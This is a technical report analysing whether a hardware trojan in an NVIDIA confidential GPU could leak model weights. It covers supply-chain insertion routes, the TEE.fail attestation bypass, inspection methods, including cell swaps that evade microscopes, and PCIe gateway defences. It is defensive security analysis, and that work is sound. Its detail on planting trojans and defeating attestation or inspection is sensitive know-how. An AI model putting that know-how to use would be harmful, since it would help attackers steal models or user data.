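The attacker would also have few chances to get the trojan right. Researchers can correct a mistake in an FPGA design and reload it the same day, but a mistake in a GPU's circuits stays until the manufacturer makes a new version of the chip. A well-funded attacker with the full design could simulate the trojan first, but one who had only the layout would find this much harder.

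### Who could put a trojan in the GPU?

King and colleagues list design, fabrication, packaging, testing and final assembly as opportunities to insert malicious hardware, though some are more useful than others for this attack.

| Who | Access they would need | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA employee, or an intruder in its systems | The ability to change the chip's source code | Other engineers review and test the design |
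| Supplier of a circuit block | A block in the GPU that handles plaintext | The block may not be able to send data to the host |
| Someone who controls the design software | The version of the software that NVIDIA uses | NVIDIA may check the software's output against its source code |
| Foundry | The chip's layout and the masks used to print it | Working out what the circuits do and adding to them without causing errors |
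| Packaging plant | The finished silicon and the package's wiring | It can add components, but can't redesign the GPU's circuits |
| Tester or server assembler | The packaged GPU | It can swap the GPU for another, but needs a trojaned one to put in its place |

An attacker inside the design process has the clearest route, because most of the published experiments started from source code or a similar description of the circuit. Adding a few dozen lines of code was enough to break the Leon3 processor's memory protection. NVIDIA's design is much larger, which could make a small change easier to miss, but the company has many more people and automated tests checking it.

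Outside suppliers are a realistic risk for chips in general. Raparti and Pasricha write that designers increasingly buy their on-chip networks from other companies, and Jacob and colleagues point to a "realistic lack of security review" by companies that build purchased blocks into their products. It is unclear how far either point applies to NVIDIA, or which parts of its GPUs come from suppliers.

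FINN-Tro shows that altered design software can insert a trojan without changing the user's model. FINN's tests did not detect the trojan. Makers of commercial chips normally use software that checks whether the final circuit has the same logic as the source code, so this kind of attack would probably be harder against NVIDIA.

The foundry is the least tested route. Raparti and Pasricha say that an attacker there could insert a trojan by reverse engineering the design, but they did not try this. An attacker might choose this route because one change to the masks could affect thousands of GPUs.

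King and colleagues doubted that amateurs would attempt something this expensive, but thought governments, organised crime and terrorist groups would if the results were valuable enough. For a modern GPU, a government seems much more likely than the other two. It could recruit an insider, break into a designer's systems, or use its legal powers. Clements and Lao suggest that a government might pressure a foundry, or even the designer, to alter products for overseas customers.

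Even a government would have to insert the trojan well before the GPUs reached customers, without knowing exactly which servers would later run the models it wanted. Putting the trojan in every chip would make it more likely to reach the right servers, but would also give more people a chance to find it.

### Is there evidence of backdoors in real chips?

In the most relevant recent case, China's internet regulator questioned NVIDIA in 2025 about its H20 chip. NVIDIA denied that the chip had a backdoor, and nobody appears to have published an analysis of its circuits since then that shows one.

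A backdoor that NVIDIA built on purpose would be technically easier than most of the routes in the table, because the company controls the design. But it could lose customers worldwide if anyone found the backdoor. The H20 dispute therefore provides little evidence about whether an outsider could insert a trojan without NVIDIA's knowledge.

In documented cases, people have tampered with products before they reached customers. King and colleagues mention iPods that Apple shipped with a computer virus in 2006, and external hard drives sold in Taiwan with software that sent personal data to an attacker. They acknowledge that none of their examples involved malicious circuits. The closest is from the Cold War, when Russian agents intercepted typewriters bound for the US embassy in Moscow and modified them to copy whatever the staff typed. Like the GPU trojan, the modified typewriters worked normally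 while leaking data, but altering a typewriter in transit is much easier than changing the circuits of a GPU.

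## Can attestation or chip inspection reveal the trojan?

Attestation can't reveal the trojan, because it checks the GPU's identity, firmware and settings but not its circuits. Inspecting the chip can reveal some trojans, but which inspection works depends on where the attacker made the change. Comparing a chip with its design files can expose a change made at the foundry, but not one that is already in the design files.

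### What does GPU attestation check?

Gu and colleagues traced the process on the H100 by intercepting calls to NVIDIA's attestation software. A program called the verifier does the checking, usually inside the CVM:

1. Each GPU has a unique device key, which the manufacturer burns into fuses on the chip. Nobody can change it afterward.
2. When the GPU starts, it combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key, the attestation key. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the underlying data changes.
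3. The verifier collects five certificates. One ties the attestation key to the device key, and the others tie the device key to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, so that a compromised driver can't supply a false one.
4. The verifier asks an NVIDIA online service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
5. The GPU sends a report of 64 measurements, signed with the attestation key, along with its driver and firmware versions.
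6. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of correct values for those versions and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means that the GPU fails.

If the GPU passes, the customer can allow programs to use it.

None of these steps examines the circuits. The measurements cover data such as firmware code and configuration settings, and a chip can't compute a hash of its own wiring. *PAL*M* (2026), a paper on attestation for large generative models, explicitly assumes that the H100's hardware is trustworthy and relies on it to measure and report its own configuration.

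If an attacker alters the circuits before the factory installs the device key, the factory gives the altered chip a real key, and NVIDIA certifies it. The chip runs NVIDIA's unmodified firmware, so its measurements match the reference values. NVIDIA doesn't know about the trojan, so it has not revoked the certificates. The GPU therefore passes every attestation check.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes identifying a GPU by its physical behaviour, using small differences in memory timing and without the vendor's keys. Such identification could show a customer that they are still using the same GPU as last month, but not that it was free of trojans to begin with.

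If someone found the trojan, NVIDIA could revoke the affected GPUs' certificates, and verifiers would then reject those GPUs during the revocation check. But if every GPU of that model had the trojan, NVIDIA would have to end confidential computing on the whole product, which it might be slow to do.

### How did TEE.fail get past attestation?

In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that made unprotected machines pass attestation. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe an interposer for DDR5, the type of main memory in current servers. They built it from second-hand parts for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

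Intel encrypts a CVM's memory deterministically, so writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone watching the memory bus can't decrypt the data but can recognise when a value repeats. The team used this to watch Intel's attestation software sign a report. During signing, a secret number determines which table entries the software looks up. By matching ciphertexts to table entries, the team learned the secret a few bits at a time and recovered an Intel attestation key from one signing operation. The machine was fully patched, and Intel's system rated it as trusted.

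With that key, the team could sign a report stating that any machine was a genuine Intel CVM. They ran programs without protection and presented an attestation report from a real confidential GPU in another computer, so they did not need to extract a key from an NVIDIA GPU. According to the article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, the borrowed report worked because NVIDIA's reports don't identify the CVM that the GPU is serving.

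Intel (2025) responded that physical attacks of this type were outside its threat model. The attack also affects AMD's processors, where Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from inside a CVM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason as Intel for not planning a fix.

TEE.fail and a GPU trojan both leave a customer with a valid GPU report and exposed data, but for different reasons:

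| | TEE.fail | Trojaned GPU |
|---|---|---|
| **What is false** | The claim that the customer's program is running in a protected CVM with that GPU | Nothing in the report |
| **Which GPU signs the report** | A real GPU in another computer | The GPU that processes the customer's data |
| **What the attacker needs** | Physical access to a server | Access to the chip's design or production, and software on the host |
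| **Would tying the report to the right machine help?** | Yes | No |

Several groups are trying to tie reports to machines more securely. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) places the GPU's report inside the CPU's report, so that a single signature covers both. This stops an attacker from pairing a real CPU report with a GPU report from another machine. But anyone who had stolen Intel's key could still sign a CPU report with such a GPU report inside it.

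Tying an attestation report to a network connection is also difficult. SC Media UK describes a test of seven methods for doing this. With all seven, a customer could still verify a legitimate server and then encrypt data to a malicious one. Chuang and colleagues note that some services now check whether a machine is in a secure data centre, and suggest that customers accept only specific CPUs known to be in secure places.

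If all these measures worked, a customer could be sure that their model was on one particular GPU in a guarded building, but that GPU could still have a trojan.

### Could design verification rule out a trojan?

Information-flow verification is probably the check best suited to this attack. It analyses a chip's source code to trace where data can go. Here, it would check that data from the compute protected region (CPR) never leaves the GPU unencrypted.

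The verification software labels each signal as secret or public. Everything in the CPR starts as secret, and the label spreads to anything computed from it. For example, if a circuit adds a secret number to a public one, the sum is secret. Only the encryption hardware may turn secret data into public data. If a secret signal can reach the PCIe or NVLink connection by any other route, the design fails verification.

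For a circuit with no encryption, the rule has a simple mathematical form. Let s be the secret data, p the public inputs, and O(s, p) everything that leaves the chip. For any two secrets s₁ and s₂, and any p:

O(s₁, p) = O(s₂, p)

Under this strict rule, changing the secret must not change what an outsider can observe. A GPU can't meet it because its ciphertext depends on the plaintext, so the designers need an exception for encrypted output. The exception has to be exact, and should require the session key that the GPU shares with the CVM and a new initialization vector for each message, because data encrypted in some other way might not be safe.

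A successful proof covers every possible input, unlike a test, so it applies even to circuits that are dormant almost all the time. The designers also don't have to guess what a trojan might look like. A circuit that copies weights to shared memory would break the rule because it creates an unencrypted route out.

Applying this to a whole GPU would be a very large project. Engineers would probably prove the rule separately for the copy engines, the memory management unit, the firewalls and the external connections, and then prove that the pieces fit together. They would also need to include every debugging and management connection, since omitting one could leave a gap. If the duration of a transfer depends on secret data, a strict proof fails even when no weights have leaked, so the engineers would have to decide how much of this timing variation to tolerate.

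Outsiders can't run this check because they don't have NVIDIA's source code. They would have to trust the company's own verification or an auditor it had given access to. The proof also covers only the source code, so it applies to the finished chip only if the chip matches that code.

### How well do microscopes find altered circuits?

Inspectors can photograph a chip's circuits with an electron microscope and compare them with the design files. Puschner, Kison and colleagues reported the best-known public test in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). They assumed that the original layout was clean and that any tampering happened during manufacturing or transport.

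Chip designers build most logic from standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits such as logic gates. Filler cells occupy the gaps and do no computing. The red team created ten random mismatches between each of four chips and its design file. On each chip, four mismatches were working cells where the file showed filler, and the other six were working cells where the file showed a different working cell. In total, 40 of 3.4 million cells differed, or about 0.001%.

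The blue team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip to expose the cells. They photographed them and used software to check each cell against the file. The chips came from four manufacturing generations, which the industry labels in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. These are the results that Puschner and colleagues presented:

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
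|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Added cells found** | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| **Replaced cells found** | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| **False alarms** | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| **Area inspected** | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| **Imaging time** | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the newest chip. The result for added cells is encouraging, because a trojan that copies tensors probably needs new circuitry. However, the red team placed the changes at random and did not try to hide them.

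#### Cells that look the same

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reexamined the same photographs in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* to find out why the newest chip was harder to inspect. Either the image quality was poor, which better microscopes could fix, or some cells in newer chips really do look alike.

They compared the positions of vias, the vertical connections between layers of a chip. To reduce the effect of dust and blur, they combined 50 examples of each type of cell into one reference pattern. With this method, they found all the changes, including the three that the earlier study missed, and had fewer false alarms on three of the four chips.

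But they also found pairs of cells with different functions and identical via patterns: five at 28 nm, one each at 90 and 40 nm, and none at 65 nm. Most of the closest matches paired a cell with one that gives the opposite output. Better software can't tell two cells apart if they look the same in the photographs.

Dorschel and colleagues demonstrated the risk on layouts of Ibex, a small open-source processor, by swapping two cells in one version and three in another. The swaps disabled the processor's privilege check, so any program could access protected memory. The team simulated the circuits but did not manufacture them. They already had photographs of nearly all the cells involved, so they could tell that the swaps would not show up in such images.

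The altered processor would be easy to catch in use because it always lets every program through. Dorschel and colleagues write that a version with a trigger would need many more changes. A GPU trojan would probably need more too, since it has to move data as well as bypass a protection. Each extra change gives inspectors something else to find.

Designers can also prevent much of the problem by identifying cells that look alike and leaving them out of security-critical chips. Dorschel and colleagues expect this to have little effect on area or speed. A fully malicious foundry could still tamper with a chip by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon instead of its visible shapes. Some microscopes can reveal such changes, but using them on an entire chip would be expensive.

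#### From a test chip to a GPU

The H100's processor is far larger than the test chips, at about 814 square millimetres. At the speed of the 28 nm inspection, imaging all of it would take:

(36 / 0.962) × 814 ≈ 30,500 hours

That is about three and a half years on one microscope. A well-funded laboratory could use many microscopes or faster ones, but the H100's circuits are much smaller than those of a 28 nm chip, so inspectors would need more detailed images.

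The 28 nm inspection also produced about one false alarm for every 4,100 cells. At that rate, people would have to review nearly 250,000 false alarms on a chip with a billion cells, although the newer method should reduce this number.

Inspectors could save time by imaging only the circuits that encrypt data or send it off the chip. If these took up 5% of the H100, the job would take about 1,500 hours, or two months on one microscope. But the inspectors would need NVIDIA's help to find those circuits, and they would miss any trojan contained in the other 95%.

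### How many chips would inspectors have to open?

This kind of inspection destroys the chip, so nobody can use it on the GPUs that will hold the weights. Dorschel and colleagues write that X-ray methods can examine a chip without destroying it, but so far they either need a particle accelerator or can't show enough detail. Inspectors therefore have to open a sample of the GPUs and draw conclusions about the rest.

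If a fraction p of the chips are altered and inspectors choose n at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of chips are altered, 300 samples give 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The number of samples needed rises quickly as altered chips become rarer:

| Share of chips altered | Samples for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
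| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The formula applies only if the inspectors sample at random from all the chips they want to draw conclusions about. If the supplier picks the samples, it could leave out altered chips.

Having an altered chip in the sample is also not the same as noticing the alteration. Suppose inspectors recognise an altered chip half the time. If each chip gave them a fresh, independent chance, the overall chance of success with 300 samples would be:

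1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.5)³⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

But the altered chips may all contain the same trojan, so an inspector who can't see it in one chip probably won't see it in the next. In the worst case, the chance of finding the trojan is only half of 95%, or about 48%, and opening more chips would hardly improve it.

The main obstacle is imaging time. At an assumed price of $30,000 per GPU, 300 samples would cost $9 million, which a large AI company could afford. But imaging all of them completely, at the speed calculated above, would take one microscope about a thousand years. Sampling on this scale would be realistic only if inspectors had much faster equipment or imaged only small parts of each chip.

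### What if every chip has the trojan?

If the trojan is in the shared design, every chip contains it (p = 1). Inspectors can therefore examine any chip, but they would still have difficulty recognising the alteration. Opening more GPUs or comparing them with one another would not help, because they all have the same circuits.

To recognise the trojan, inspectors need a trustworthy reference. Whether they have one depends on where the attacker made the change:

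| Where the change was made | Chips affected | Reference that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code or a purchased circuit block | All | The security rule that the design is supposed to follow |
| Design software | All chips that used its output | The source code |
| Foundry masks | All chips printed with those masks | The layout that the designer sent to the foundry |
| Some batches, or single chips | A fraction | The layout, or a clean chip |
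| One server in transit | One | A record of the server as it left the factory |

If the trojan was added by changing the masks, inspecting one chip thoroughly is better than inspecting many quickly. The Red Team vs. Blue Team method suits this case because the designer still has a clean layout.

The method fails if the trojan was added in the source code, because the chip then matches its layout. The trojan might be visible in both, but someone would have to understand what the circuit does and realise that it shouldn't be there. Information-flow verification addresses this problem.

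Defenders can keep looking for a trojan after a first inspection fails, because researchers with better tools can still buy the GPU and open it years after it goes on sale.

### What can electrical tests add?

Electrical tests don't destroy the chip, so a manufacturer or customer can run them on every GPU. In a functional test, engineers send inputs to the chip and check the outputs. This is good at finding broken chips, but it would miss a trojan that only copies data or stays dormant during the test.

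Engineers can also look for small changes in a chip's power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions. To do this, they need to know what readings to expect from a clean chip, which is difficult because no two chips are exactly alike. A data-centre GPU can use several hundred watts, so a change of a few milliwatts, like the one Ahmed and colleagues measured on their FPGA board, would be very hard to notice. A trojan that copied large amounts of data at high speed would probably use more power, but the GPU's other activity could hide the increase.

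Dorschel and colleagues did not try electrical or functional tests on their look-alike cells. They think these tests could find some trojans that photographs miss, but expect the stealthiest ones to be very difficult to find this way.

A customer could test for the trojan more directly by loading a fake model filled with a recognisable pattern, running it in confidential mode, and then searching for the pattern in all the memory that the host can read, including the unprotected part of the GPU's own memory. Gu and colleagues dumped memory but did not do such a search. The test would be cheap and would not require NVIDIA's design files.

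Finding the pattern would be strong evidence of a leak, although the cause might be a software bug. Not finding it would be weaker evidence that there was no leak, because a trojan might have been inactive or written the data in a form that the search didn't recognise. The test would be most useful on many GPUs and under conditions close to normal use.

### What does Apple's hardware inspection cover?

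Apple runs one of the most thorough hardware checks that any company has described for an AI service. The service, Private Cloud Compute, handles requests too demanding for a user's phone or computer. Its threat model includes supply-chain attacks and sophisticated attackers with physical access to the servers.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* outlines how the company checks servers that use its own chips. During manufacturing, Apple lists each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them. It then seals the server and activates a switch that detects tampering. When the server reaches the data centre, several teams check it again using independent records, while an outside observer watches. Apple then issues a certificate for the server, and users' devices refuse to send data to any server without one.

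These checks could catch someone who swapped a chip, added a component, attached an interposer or opened the server in transit. They are much less likely to catch a trojan inside a chip. Apple describes imaging the components, but not opening the chips to examine their circuits. A chip the foundry altered would look normal from the outside and would arrive in the same condition as it left the factory.

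Apple also tries to limit what a compromised server can collect. It hides users' identities from the systems that distribute requests, so an attacker can't steer a particular person's data to a particular server. If 1% of servers had a trojan and requests were spread evenly, the attacker would get about 1% of the requests. This does little to protect the model, because one compromised server could leak whatever weights it holds. It also doesn't help users if every server has the trojan.

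In June 2026, Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, where it runs on other companies' chips. NVIDIA confirmed that these include its Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two precautions against supply-chain attacks:

- Apple keeps a ledger of all the hardware in the service. Entries can be added but not removed without leaving evidence.
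- For any component that could leak user data, the attestation of its software relies on hardware from at least two independent vendors.

The second precaution would make an attack like TEE.fail harder, because stealing one vendor's key would no longer be enough. It would not expose a trojan in the GPU, since both vendors' hardware would be attesting to the software, and the software would be genuine. The ledger would be more useful after researchers found a trojan in a batch of GPUs, because Apple could then look up which servers contained those GPUs and stop sending data to those servers.

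## Can a device outside the GPU detect or block the copying?

A separate device on the GPU's PCIe link could detect a large plaintext copy. If the device also encrypted everything the GPU sent, it could make the copy useless to the host. Researchers have built devices that do much of this, but designed them to protect an honest accelerator from a malicious host. Nobody appears to have tested one against an accelerator with a trojan.

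The device would sit between the GPU and the CPU's root port, so that every PCIe packet between them had to pass through it. It would need its own attestation, and the host must not be able to change its settings. It should come from a different manufacturer than the GPU, because an attacker inside one company could otherwise compromise both.

### What could the device check?

Each PCIe packet has a header, which gives the packet's type, sender, destination address and length. Any data follows as the payload. The device could make three kinds of check:

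| Check | What the device needs | What it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Destination address | A list of the CVM's buffers | Writes to any other part of host memory |
| Amount of data | A record of what the CVM requested | Large copies that the CVM did not request |
| Authentication | The session key | Plaintext, or data encrypted with a different key |

Checking addresses is the easiest method, but it doesn't stop the GPU from copying data to a bounce buffer, where the GPU is allowed to write and the host can read. It is more useful against copies in the unprotected part of the GPU's own memory. The host reads that memory over the PCIe link, so the device could refuse most of these reads, which the IOMMU can't do.

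### How would byte accounting work?

The CVM knows how much data it has asked the GPU to return. The device can compare this with the amount that actually left:

unexplained data = payload that left the GPU − data the CVM requested − expected overhead

Suppose the CVM requests 100 GB of results in an hour, in 1 MB messages. Each message has a 16-byte authentication tag. The GPU also sends control traffic, such as replies to commands, which we assume totals 0.2 GB.

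| Item | Amount in one hour |
|---|---|
| Requested results | 100 GB |
| Tags on 100,000 messages | 0.0016 GB |
| Control traffic | 0.2 GB |
| **Expected total** | **about 100.2 GB** |
| **Payload the device counted** | **180.2 GB** |
| **Unexplained** | **80 GB** |

The unexplained 80 GB is as much as an H100's whole memory holds, so the device should raise an alarm or cut the connection.

The device should count only payload bytes. PCIe often splits data into pieces of 256 bytes and adds about 24 bytes of header and other overhead to each. A device that counted whole packets would overcount by about 17 GB in this example.

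The estimate of control traffic will never be exact, so the device has to allow some difference between the estimated and actual traffic. This allowance limits how quickly a trojan could copy data without setting off the alarm. Copying 80 GB would take at least 80 hours with an allowance of 1 GB per hour, and at least 1,600 hours (about 67 days) with 0.05 GB per hour.

Byte accounting is therefore better at protecting weights than user data. Even the smaller allowance lets out 1.2 GB a day, more than all the text the eight-GPU server in the earlier example produces.

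The owner can make the count more precise by reducing the legitimate traffic. A language model computes a score for every possible next token. If there are 128,000 possible tokens and each score takes two bytes, sending all the scores to the CVM takes 256,000 bytes for each token of the reply. At 2,500 tokens per second, that is 2.3 TB an hour, and a 1% error in the count would be 23 GB. If the GPU selects the token and sends only a four-byte number for it, the total is 36 MB an hour.

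#### Where would the expected figure come from?

The owner has to work out the normal amount of traffic from the requests that software in the CVM makes. Measuring the suspect GPU instead is unreliable, because a trojan that was copying data at the time would add its own traffic to the baseline.

This would be difficult with NVIDIA's current software. CUDA is partly closed-source, and Gu and colleagues could not follow all the data it handles. An owner would probably need NVIDIA to document how much traffic each operation creates, or to add a counter to the driver.

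The CVM's reports would also have to reach the device through the untrusted host, so the CVM should authenticate and number them, and the device should treat a missing report as a failure. A hostile host could then interrupt the service but could not hide a leak by deleting reports.

### Does random-looking data mean that the GPU encrypted it properly?

A device without the session key could test whether payloads look random. Plaintext weights usually don't, because most are small numbers and many of their leading bits are alike. Finding such data in a bounce buffer would be strong evidence of a leak.

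But passing the test proves very little, because well-encrypted data looks random whatever key the sender used. The device therefore can't tell whether only the CVM can decrypt it. Compressed data can also look nearly random, and so does everything on an encrypted PCIe link.

If the device has the session key, it can recompute each message's authentication tag and reject data that doesn't match. But it can't check the tag until it has processed the whole message, and a 64-megabyte message fills 250,000 packets of 256 bytes. The device must either hold the packets until then, which takes memory and time, or let them through and raise an alarm afterward if the check fails.

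A more basic problem with checking the GPU's own encryption is that a malicious GPU also has the session key, so a valid tag doesn't show that the CVM requested the data.

A gateway that does the encrypting itself avoids this problem. The gateway and the CVM share a key that neither the GPU nor the host has. The gateway uses this key to encrypt everything the GPU writes to a bounce buffer, including a trojan's copy.

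The disadvantage is that the gateway becomes part of the trusted computing base. It handles plaintext and holds the keys, so a trojan in the gateway could leak the same data as a trojan in the GPU. But the gateway is a much simpler chip, so an owner might be able to inspect it more thoroughly.

### What have researchers built?

#### HETEE

*Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2019) describes HETEE, which puts GPUs behind a PCIe switch. A small, separate computer called the security controller operates the switch. For confidential work, this controller disconnects a GPU from the host and takes charge of it. Customers send encrypted programs and data to a queue. The controller decrypts them, runs the programs on the GPU using its own copy of the GPU's driver, and encrypts the results.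 It can later reset the GPU and return it to the host for ordinary work.

Zhu and colleagues describe the controller as the only unit that needs to be trusted, but they assume that a GPU's firmware obeys the reset command and that the reset returns the GPU to a trusted state. A reset can remove malicious software but not a malicious circuit. HETEE's threat model covers a malicious host and people with physical access to the server, but not a malicious accelerator.

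The design might still block the attack in its simplest form. While a GPU is doing confidential work, it has no direct connection to the host's memory, so a plaintext copy could go only to memory that the controller manages. This protection depends on the switch as well as the controller. It also becomes less reliable when the GPU returns to the host, because the GPU's own circuits are responsible for erasing the data. An owner worried about trojans would have to reserve the GPU for confidential work, or at least cut its power between uses. Zhu and colleagues found that a full power cycle was the most thorough way to clear a GPU, but it took minutes.

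Their partial prototype reduced throughput by an average of 12.34% when running neural networks and 9.87% when training them. The time to produce a single result rose by 121.4%. Some of this delay arose because the prototype's controller could not run NVIDIA's software, so the team ran that software on the host and had to copy data back and forth. *Enabling Rack-scale Confidential Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2020) reports smaller losses for a more complete system. On ResNet152, an image-recognition network, throughput fell by at most 2.17% when running the model and 0.95% when training it.

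The 2019 paper estimates that the extra hardware for eight GPUs would cost $2,779, about 4% of the price of eight NVIDIA V100 GPUs at the time.

#### ccAI

ccAI is closer to the gateway described above. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *ccAI*, built a controller that sits between an accelerator and the PCIe bus, and added software to the CVM that works with it. The controller checks each packet's type, sender, recipient and address against a set of rules, then treats it in one of four ways:

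| Kind of packet | What the controller does |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised requests | Blocks them |
| Model weights, user data and results | Encrypts or decrypts them and checks that nobody has altered them |
| Commands and non-sensitive code | Leaves them in plaintext, but checks them for tampering |
| Interrupts and harmless status requests | Passes them on unchanged |

The accelerator doesn't need encryption hardware, because the controller handles the encryption. Wang and colleagues tested the system with five accelerators, including NVIDIA's A100 and chips from Tenstorrent and Enflame, without changing their drivers.

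On an A100 running a language model with 7 billion parameters, ccAI increased the total time per reply by 0.05% to 5.67%. The overhead was below 1% for one request at a time and around 5% for large batches. An earlier, less optimized version, which exchanged many more messages between the CVM and the controller, took roughly eight to ten times as long.

The threat model again covers a malicious host, other malicious devices and people who tap the PCIe bus. Wang and colleagues trust the accelerator's vendor and assume that the accelerator's firmware contains no malicious code. The connection between the controller and the accelerator carries plaintext, so they seal both devices in a case with pressure and temperature sensors. The attestation report includes the sensor readings, so a customer can check whether anyone has opened the case.

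ccAI might nevertheless stop most of a trojan's copying. If the rules covered everything the accelerator sent, the controller would encrypt copies written to the CVM's buffers and block copies sent elsewhere. A trojan would be left with the packets that the controller passes on in plaintext, and the controller could limit how many of these it allowed. This is an inference from the design, not something that Wang and colleagues tested.

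They also exclude side channels, which are indirect signals such as the timing of messages. Checks on addresses, sizes and keys can't rule out these small leaks, which are a greater concern for short secrets, such as keys and passwords, than for a terabyte of weights.

The prototype adds about 3,100 lines of code to each CVM. Its controller runs on an FPGA and uses about 219,000 lookup tables and 196,000 registers. The controller is far smaller than a modern GPU, but still too large to check by hand.

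#### Combining a gateway with a confidential GPU

ccAI's controller replaces encryption in the accelerator, but an owner could in principle use both. The GPU would encrypt its results with one key and the gateway would encrypt them again with another. The CVM would have both keys.

An attacker would have to compromise both chips to get bulk plaintext out over PCIe, because the gateway would encrypt any plaintext that a trojan in the GPU copied, and a trojan in the gateway would receive data that the GPU had already encrypted. However, the CVM would have to encrypt and decrypt everything twice, and CPU encryption already limits transfers on some systems.

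### Does removing the CPU from the TCB help?

Thiergart and colleagues highlight Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that reduces the amount of trusted hardware by removing the CPU from the trusted computing base. The accelerator controls access to its own memory, and its firmware checks that tasks run in an approved order. This helps if the CPU or its CVM technology has a flaw, but it makes security depend even more on the accelerator.

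| Design | Trusts the server's CPU? | Trusts a separate device? | Trusts the accelerator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's confidential mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| HETEE | No | Yes | Yes, after a reset |
| ccAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ascend-CC | No | No | Yes |

These designs mainly aim to protect the accelerator's data from everything around it, and none treats the accelerator itself as an attacker. Another proposal, *Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale* (Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024), uses a separate hardware controller to protect data on older accelerators that have no confidential mode.

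### Could an independent security chip do the job?

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose adding a separate security chip to AI accelerators so that a developer can prove to others, such as foreign governments, what it has used the accelerators for. The chip's design would be open to audit, and a secure enclosure would protect the chip from tampering.

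One version, which Petrie and Aarne call an interlock, gives the security chip direct access to the data going in and out of the accelerator, so its checks would not require trust in the accelerator's internal operation. A defence against trojans must also work without that trust, but Petrie and Aarne want to verify how people use a chip, not to stop the chip from leaking to its host.

The best place for the security chip depends on the threat:

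- **Inside the accelerator's silicon.** Petrie and Aarne note that this makes the chip harder to bypass or leave out. But an attacker at the foundry could then alter both the accelerator and the circuit that is supposed to check it.
- **In a spare PCIe slot.** A device there could ask to read the GPU's memory, but it would not be on the path between the GPU and the host. NVIDIA's confidential mode also blocks such reads at present.
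- **In the network card.** Petrie and Aarne consider this promising because other companies might be able to do it without the accelerator's manufacturer. It could check data that leaves through the card, but not a copy that the GPU writes to host memory.

For this attack, a separately made device on the GPU's own PCIe link is probably the best choice. It could also arrive sooner than security chips built into accelerators. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with such chips would take about four to eight years to replace older ones in frontier AI development, counting from when the manufacturer starts work.

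### What does the SL5 draft require of accelerators?

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues puts most of its safeguards for accelerators inside the chip itself:

- The accelerator decides which parts of its memory the host can access, and the host can't override this.
- It blocks the host's access before it decrypts data, and finishes encrypting the data before it restores access.
- It encrypts everything it sends to other accelerators.
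- It runs only signed firmware and programs.
- Its tamper protection covers the compute cores and memory, where the data is in plaintext, as well as the stored keys.

These requirements would make a compromised host less dangerous, but a malicious accelerator could ignore them. Existing chips also don't meet all of them. Thiergart and colleagues write that Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks depend on the CPU's protected environment. They say it is an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

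The draft's supply-chain rules address trojans more directly. Chip makers have to use anti-tamper measures during design, manufacturing and assembly, and suppliers have to pass security requirements on to their subcontractors. The buyer should screen people who have access to hardware development. It should also inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterward, using methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.

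Buyers also have to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. The tests check that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation works, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. A GPU with a trojan could pass all three, because none of them checks for data that the GPU writes to the host without a request. Adding a device that counts outgoing data would make the tests much more relevant to this attack.

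Thiergart and colleagues use independent devices to protect connections between sites. Their draft requires at least two network encryptors from different suppliers, connected in series, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Combining a confidential GPU with a separate gateway would apply the same principle inside a server.

According to the draft, buyers should agree on security features with chip makers before the design goes to the foundry. That would also be the time to ask for the driver counters and traffic documentation that byte accounting needs.

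### What about NVLink?

A device on the PCIe link can't see what a GPU sends over NVLink. In an eight-GPU server, one GPU could pass its data to another, which could then write it to the host. The owner would therefore need a device on every GPU's PCIe link.

Any connection between an NVLink switch and the host would need the same checks as a GPU's connection to the host. According to NVIDIA, attestation in Hopper's Protected PCIe mode covers the switches as well as the GPUs. If the owner monitored every connection from the GPUs and switches to the host, traffic between the GPUs would matter less, because a copy would still have to pass a monitor to reach host memory.

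Monitoring NVLink directly would be much harder. An H100 can send about 450 GB/s over NVLink, roughly seven times as much as over PCIe, and NVIDIA controls the technology.

Monitoring is harder in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks because NVLink connects GPUs in different servers, so the owner would have to monitor every server in the rack. Each CPU also connects to its GPUs mainly through a form of NVLink instead of PCIe. This link runs between chips on the same board, with no slot for another company's device. The CPU could check the data as it arrived, but NVIDIA also designs the CPU, so the check would not be independent of the GPU's maker.

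## Can a GPU compute without seeing the plaintext?

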